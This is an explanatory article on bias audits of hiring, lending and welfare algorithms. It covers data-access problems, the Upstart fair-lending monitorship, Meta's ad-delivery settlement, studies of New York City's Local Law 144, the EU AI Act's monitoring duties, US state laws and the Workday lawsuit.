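At Barcelona's public job service, secrecy and poor record-keeping left each party with only part of the information. The supplier, TalentClue, knew how its platform ranked candidates, the agency knew whom its analysts had shortlisted, and the employers knew whom they had hired. Galdón-Clavell reports that TalentClue also withheld the results of any fairness tests it had run.

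The agency had also kept no record of its analysts' search terms or of the candidates each search left out. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. An auditor therefore can't check whether such filters explain why the records include nobody aged 55 or over, even with complete access to the supplier's code.

A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that public bodies should use contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. The contracts should also include the right to keep old versions of the model, or at least to have the provider run them on request.

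The terms of the job can limit what a hired auditor examines. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined its scope. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting the analysis, according to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). An auditor may also have to accept the system's objective as given. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A test of how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would have missed this disparity. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised Black patients' share of the places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

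People affected by a system see things that no company does, such as one applicant's rejections by many employers. They can't see how the system treated anyone else, though, so an auditor can use a single complaint to decide where to look but not to establish a disparity.

### Matched accounts and donated data

Outsiders who can't get a system's records often collect their own data. Some run matched test accounts, which behave identically and differ only in one trait, such as sex. Others collect donated data by recording what a platform shows real users who have agreed to take part. The Markup's Citizen Browser project used donated data to investigate discriminatory advertising on Facebook.

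Matched accounts can reveal a feedback loop that depends on one user's history, such as a chatbot's stored memories, but they are much less useful when the system learns from all its users. A researcher who repeats the test each month may see the gap between the accounts grow, but can't tell whether the platform retrained its model on skewed clicks, changed a setting or gained new advertisers. Distinguishing these causes would require the frozen model and the training data.

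Donated data come from real people's experience, but the samples are small and self-selected. Suppose 500 women and 500 men donate data, and 8 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men see a certain job advert. Chance alone typically moves the gap by nearly 2 points, so researchers could not tell whether it had doubled or stayed the same. Donors also drop out, and if the women who stay are unusually active users, the gap can change even though the platform has not changed.

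### Running outsiders' tests on the inside

Amsterdam let journalists test its welfare model without seeing applicants' records. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents, code and data. The city promptly released the code and documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing the records. The journalists therefore designed tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the journalists received only totals. These counted right and wrong flags for eight demographic splits, in the training data, the first test and the live pilot, before and after the city corrected the model.

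The journalists could tell from the totals that the bias had reversed, but the work was slow and they had to trust that the city had not altered the numbers. They saw no sign that it had. They were more concerned that the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and that some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Separate totals for women and for migrants also can't show how the model treated migrant women, so someone has to think to request totals for that group.

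Several of these problems have practical remedies. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme where auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. The city could also leave a sealed copy of the data with an independent body, which could rerun a few of the tests and compare the results.

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, refused a similar request. GIJN's *How We Did It* recounts how Amnesty International spent more than two years investigating the agency's fraud-detection algorithms. The agency supplied partly redacted documents but rejected a joint audit. Amnesty still learned from the documents that one model scored people on their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, and from 34 interviews how the fraud investigations affected people. It could not measure how often the system wrongly flagged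 members of any group.

The agency told Amnesty that it held no demographic data on the people it scored and that it overwrote its records of high-risk cases. If so, even a court could not now obtain a history of the disparity from the agency, because it did not keep the records an audit would need.

### What audits have lacked

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Academics mostly measured systems, and seldom worked with the people affected, demanded a specific change or planned how to get their results to someone who could act. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5 per cent of abstracts and "accountability" in 14 per cent.

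Audits outside universities more often led to consequences. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. Birhane and colleagues credit journalists with the most impact. But the researchers searched for academic studies systematically and chose prominent organisations as examples of the other types, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It still helps auditors to name the target and the change they want, and to find out who has the power to order it. These steps mattered more than the timing of an audit or the type of auditor.

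Most of these audits were also one-time investigations. In two American cases, an outside examiner returned to the same company over several years, which is closer to what auditing a changing system requires.

### The Upstart monitor, 2020 to 2024

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model uses unconventional data, including where applicants studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that this could penalise graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. The agreement required Upstart to hire the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor to carry out repeated tests (NAACP LDF, 2020).

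The monitor published four reports. It found no quantitative evidence that any single input acted as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not rule out that combinations of inputs did. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 per cent of white applicants' in early 2021, and again a year later. The public version of Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) leaves out commercially sensitive results and gives no exact ratio, so readers can't tell whether the gap widened or narrowed between the monitor's measurements.

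The monitor then looked for models that would approve more Black applicants and still predict well. It focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

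Model 2 predicted defaults essentially as well as Upstart's model. Its extra errors came from predicting early repayment, which also reduces lenders' profits. The profit estimates treat Upstart's own predictions as the truth, although the monitor knew they were not. The monitor also had no repayment records for people Upstart had refused, a problem known as selective labels that even full access to a company's data does not solve.

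Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates instead of recommending Model 2. Upstart accepted most of the procedure, agreeing to test for disparities before every update and to search for a fairer model whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much less accurate a fairer model could be.

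An invented example shows how Upstart and the monitor can reach different conclusions about the same fairer model. Suppose Upstart's existing model has error scores of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five sets of loans, and a fairer model scores 92, 97, 102, 107 and 112. Upstart compares the models set by set and finds the fairer one worse by 2 points every time. The monitor asks whether the fairer model falls within the existing model's normal range, and 2 points is small compared with the 20-point spread in that model's scores. The loss is real, as Upstart says, but the monitor is right that it may not matter to the business. Upstart's rule would rarely allow a fairer model, because developers choose the existing one for its accuracy. Under the monitor's rule, small losses could add up over many updates if each fairer model became the standard for judging the next.

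The monitorship ended in this deadlock on 27 March 2024. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) warns that a testing procedure which almost never leads to a fairer model risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its own measures achieve the same fairness objectives, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). The monitor had not verified that claim. It had found pricing disparities affecting Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below its threshold for concern, although the same announcement states that it found none.

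The monitoring arrangement made Upstart fairly transparent for a private lender. Upstart had to respond to the monitor's findings, but nobody could order it to adopt the disputed recommendation. The monitor asked federal regulators for guidance on the question. Lenders may wait a long time for an answer, because by December 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was reporting a significant policy shift in fair-lending oversight, according to Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026).

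### Meta's settlement, 2022 to 2026

Meta's advertising system came under court oversight after the company settled a US government case in June 2022. The government had alleged that Meta's algorithms used traits such as race and sex in choosing who saw housing adverts. Meta dropped a targeting tool called Special Ad Audiences and built the Variance Reduction System, which narrows the difference in make-up between the audience eligible to see an advert and the audience that sees it (Next TV, *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*).

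Meta and the government agreed on numerical targets. Meta had to submit regular compliance reports, which the consultancy Guidehouse checked. Guidehouse says Meta proposed it for the role and the Justice Department consented. The court had the final say in disputes over what information Meta must provide, according to Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement*. This arrangement met all three requirements of accountability for the agreed targets, at least on paper, and the Justice Department published a series of Guidehouse's reports. The Justice Department announced that the oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

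A company can meet a target and still do little for the people the target was meant to help. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advert for a flat, but 600 men and 400 women see it. Meta could equalise the audience by showing the advert to 200 more women or to 200 fewer men, but only the first gives women a better chance of finding a home. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore examine both the correction system and the settlement's choice of terms in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Guidehouse had the narrower task of verifying compliance with the agreed metrics.

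A reviewer also can't tell from the compliance figures whether the underlying algorithm is learning stronger stereotypes. If it is, and the correction works, the final audience stays balanced but the system has to make larger corrections each month. To detect this, Meta would have to log the audience the uncorrected algorithm would have chosen, without using it to deliver the advert, and let the reviewer track how far it differs from the final audience over time.

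The settlement was also limited in scope and duration. Meta first launched the system for US housing adverts and planned to extend it to US job and credit adverts, according to a company statement quoted by TipRanks. The settlement did not protect job-seekers in the Netherlands and France, where equality bodies later ruled against Meta. Its end date was fixed, regardless of whether the algorithm had stopped producing skewed audiences by then.

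### Objections to wider access

Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual records, but auditors can often work without taking the records away. They can send in tests, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, or work in a secure room, and publish only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. Refusing to hold any data on protected traits can prevent auditors from testing for discrimination, as Amnesty found with the agency in Denmark.

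Companies also fear losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can test a model through a controlled connection without copying it, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. But Relman Colfax reports that protecting Upstart's secrets made testing much slower than an internal review. If a model is updated frequently, the findings of a slow audit may apply to a version that is no longer in use.

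The Danish agency argued that disclosure would help fraudsters. That may justify withholding the exact formula from the public, but an auditor can examine it in confidence, and publishing the share of wrong flags in each group would not help fraudsters avoid being flagged. Companies can also game audits by making a system behave well on familiar test cases. Auditors can make this harder by drawing new cases from the current log without announcing them in advance.

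The conflict of interest is harder to remove when the company pays the auditor, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Upstart's monitor nevertheless reported an unwelcome disparity and disagreed with the company in public. It helped that two outside organisations had agreed to the appointment and that the reports were public. HireVue, by contrast, controlled the scope of its own audit. Financial auditing is a stronger model because US law requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and an oversight board sets common standards. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the company. Auditors who have no contract with the company are free of this conflict, but Birhane and colleagues point out that such auditors struggle to get information and are more exposed to retaliation from the companies they investigate.

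## Audit laws and what they have achieved

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to hire outside auditors for some of their recruitment software. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have had time to study its results. The European Union has adopted broader duties that do not apply yet. Illinois and California mostly leave testing to employers and act against discrimination afterwards.

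| | New York City | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Illinois and California (employment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone test? | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Data quality, accuracy and risks to people's rights, including bias | Nothing specific |
| When? | Once a year | Before sale and throughout use | No set time |
| Who does it? | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | Usually the provider itself | The employer, if it chooses |
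| Who sees the result? | Anyone who finds the employer's web page | The provider, and regulators who ask | Usually only the parties to a dispute |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing under this law | The provider must fix or withdraw the system, and may face a fine | Liability, if the tool discriminates |

### New York's annual ratio

Local Law 144 covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The auditor calculates a selection-rate ratio, which the law calls an impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.

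When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, as many do, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 120 men and 80 women, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.67.

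The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. If it fails to do so, it can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no pass mark, so it has no penalty for a low ratio, such as 0.30. Discrimination itself is covered by other laws.

A yearly figure can also hide a growing disparity. Suppose the ratio for women falls steadily from 0.94 in January to 0.70 in December. If men's selection rate and the number of applicants stay the same, the ratio for the whole year is 0.82. The employer can post that figure and keep using the tool, although it has been below the four-fifths threshold for months. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also let an audit leave out certain periods, as long as the summary discloses the omission.

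### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as a determined job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study found audits from 18 of 391 employers (5 per cent), including two reports that turned up in a follow-up survey, and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). Only 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the share with an audit was also 5 per cent.

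It doesn't follow that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- the employer doesn't use such a tool;
- it uses one but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and has chosen not to post it;
- it sends its notices by email or post;
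- it has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these cases are breaches and some are not, and an outsider can't tell which. Researchers call this "null compliance". The law's definition makes the problem worse, because two employers can use the same model and have different duties. The law applies if a tool's score counts for 51 per cent of a decision and an interview for 49, but not if those weights are reversed.

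Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had refrained from using such tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere, where applicants are assessed without an audit or a notice.

The published audits looked reassuring. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.80. They report that 96 per cent were above that threshold, but their counts give nearly 98 per cent. They think hiring tools are unlikely to treat groups this equally. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups, but its reasons are not publicly known.

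Companies have an obvious motive to hide a bad audit result. The maximum fine for a single violation lasting a whole year is $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

The study took place within months of the law taking effect and covered employers that recruit from Cornell University, mostly for professional jobs. Compliance could have been better or worse among other employers, and it could have improved since.

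### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched until November 2024 and collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80.

That result can be consistent with the earlier finding. The 13 distinct reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 per cent of ratios fall below 0.80 independently, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one such ratio. The results therefore look better when one counts ratios than when one counts audits. All the low ratios in the second study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

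Missing data are a bigger problem than either count. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues asked what would happen if every unknown applicant belonged to a single group. If a of that group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

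a/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x).

Suppose a tool selects 45 of a group's 100 known applicants and 50 per cent of the most favoured group, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants, whose group is unknown, all belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 (none of them selected) to 95/150 (all selected), and the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. On this calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent, which still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that employers post as evidence of fairness.

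The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Audits based on real records could pool several employers' data, so an employer might post an audit with little or no data on its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools.

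The audits are of little use for tracking a system over time. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the first audit, so they didn't necessarily provide new evidence. Employers or auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without a version number, nobody could tell whether a ratio had changed because of different applicants or a different model.

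Most of this would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also see limits in the law's data requirements, its choice of groups and the ratio itself. They work for Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, so they are not opposed to audits.

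### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, even though applicants usually can't see which software rejected them. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective in a review published in December 2025.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. When it judged the audits, the department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's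 technology office, though it could have done both.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations are the most promising of these measures because they could show whether a tool falls within the definition, which a missing web page cannot. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement to follow, though their firm carries out these audits and would gain from it.

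By November 2026 the department had a larger budget, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. These changes make enforcement more likely but don't guarantee it. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

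There is no good evidence that Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether discrimination has gone up or down.

### The EU's duties for systems in use

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a system's provider, and those duties continue after the sale. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

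Article 15 is unusual in explicitly mentioning feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after launch, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. This clearly covers a lender's model that retrains on its own approvals. It doesn't cover a fixed risk score that makes re-arrest more likely, because that system isn't learning. The provider would have to deal with that effect under a more general duty to manage foreseeable risks to people's rights. A provider might also argue that a model it retrains once a year and releases as a new version doesn't "continue to learn", but accepting that argument would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

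Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Much of this data has to come from deployers, whose own duties are in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor how the system works and keep the provider informed. If they have reason to think it endangers people's rights, they must stop using it and tell the regulator. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system.

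This could connect some of the records that Barcelona's job service and its supplier each kept to themselves. But deployers have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, so an organisation that learns outcomes after a year could delete the log of a decision before finding out whether it was right.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most hiring, credit and benefits software check their own compliance, rather than using an independent auditor as New York's law requires. Regulators can demand the documentation and data, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Unlike New York's law, the Act does not require impact ratios to be published.

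### A start date in December 2027

The high-risk requirements in Articles 15 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

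The new date applies to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 72, which covers monitoring by providers, is in a later chapter, so the new date doesn't apply to it. But this monitoring is meant to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so in practice it can't do much for these systems before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Whether routine retraining counts as a significant change will matter a great deal for feedback loops.

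Providers also need to know what counts as an adequate bias test, but the Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for managing bias, prEN 18283. Once the EU formally recognises a standard like this, providers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers. Until then, each provider has to choose and justify its own measures.

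Orrick reports that the same package also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change should help auditors sooner. Without such data, European auditors could have the same gaps that spoiled so many of New York's ratios.

### Colorado, Illinois, California and Washington

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes growing state and local oversight of hiring software, but few of the rules require an audit.

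As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial change. This is a sensible rule for systems that keep changing, because such a change is the event most likely to make the last assessment out of date. But in August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Its content is still in dispute, so the 2024 version is more useful as a model for other laws than as a guide to what Colorado employers must do in December 2026.

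Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, House Bill 3773, has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. It also forbids them to use postcodes as a proxy for protected traits, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. The law doesn't require employers to test their systems, but those that never do risk breaking it without knowing.

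California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions. They don't require audits, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, which may be more useful than an annual ratio for investigating a growing disparity. In July 2026 legislators were considering transparency and testing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

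The federal government has moved against state AI laws, although the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact rules in federal employment law makes state laws like Illinois's more important, since they cover discriminatory effects directly.

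### The Workday cases

Applicants can also sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that the tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In June 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reported claims that the software had blocked an applicant from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

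In July 2024 the judge in Mobley's case allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. The judge did not find in either ruling that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Still, the case shows that a lawsuit can address kinds of discrimination and obtain evidence that an audit under Local Law 144 can't. The ratios the law requires cover sex and race, but not age or disability, and its duties fall on employers even though suppliers usually hold the model and training data. A plaintiff can seek evidence from the supplier about many employers at once, which is necessary for investigating repeated rejection by the same software. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to identify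 the customers that had switched on certain AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. Job-seekers could not have compiled that list themselves, although it contains only names.

Lawsuits are a slow way to get operating data. The court gave the collective action preliminary approval more than two years after Mobley's first complaint. Evidence that the parties exchange often stays confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone outside sees the evidence. But a lawsuit obliges the company to preserve relevant records, which may save old data that would otherwise be lost.

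### Once a year or all the time

An annual audit is too infrequent for a system that updates every month, but more frequent audits would not have fixed most of what went wrong in New York. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, hardly anyone checked, and the law set no consequence for a bad ratio. A monthly requirement would not stop an employer from hiding its audits.

Continuous monitoring can catch a disparity while it is growing, but the organisation doing the monitoring may be the only one that knows. It works better combined with periodic outside audits. The provider and deployer watch the system all the time, and an outside auditor periodically checks their logs, asks what happened after each alarm, and recalculates some of the results. An update, a new threshold or a new group of applicants should also trigger a check, as the 2024 text of Colorado's law partly required.

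Small deployers are the hardest to audit, partly because of the cost and partly because they have too few applicants to give reliable results. Suppose an employer gets 50 applications from men and 50 from women in a year, and its tool gives everyone a 20 per cent chance of selection. In more than half of all years, one sex's selection rate will be less than 80 per cent of the other's by chance alone. Paying for monthly audits would not help, because each would cover fewer applicants and be even less reliable. It makes more sense for the provider to monitor the tool across all its customers, using decisions and outcomes that small employers send back, and to report results separately for each customer with enough applicants. This spreads the cost, and the separate results prevent an overall average from hiding a large disparity at one employer.

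An audit can also do harm by protecting a bad system. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that relied entirely on test data and displayed all its results in green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A rejected applicant who reads such an audit might give up on a valid complaint. Courts and regulators should ask whether the audit covered the current version of the tool, the employer's own applicants and the cut-off the employer uses.

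Employers also have a fair concern about lawsuits. If publishing a bad ratio mainly helps people sue them, they will avoid calculating it or keep it private. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish audits under a local law. Limited protection might be worth trying. An employer that promptly reports a disparity would get a fixed period to correct it before penalties apply, while applicants would keep their right to compensation. The protection should depend on reporting and correcting the disparity, because requiring a good ratio would give employers another reason to be selective about the data.
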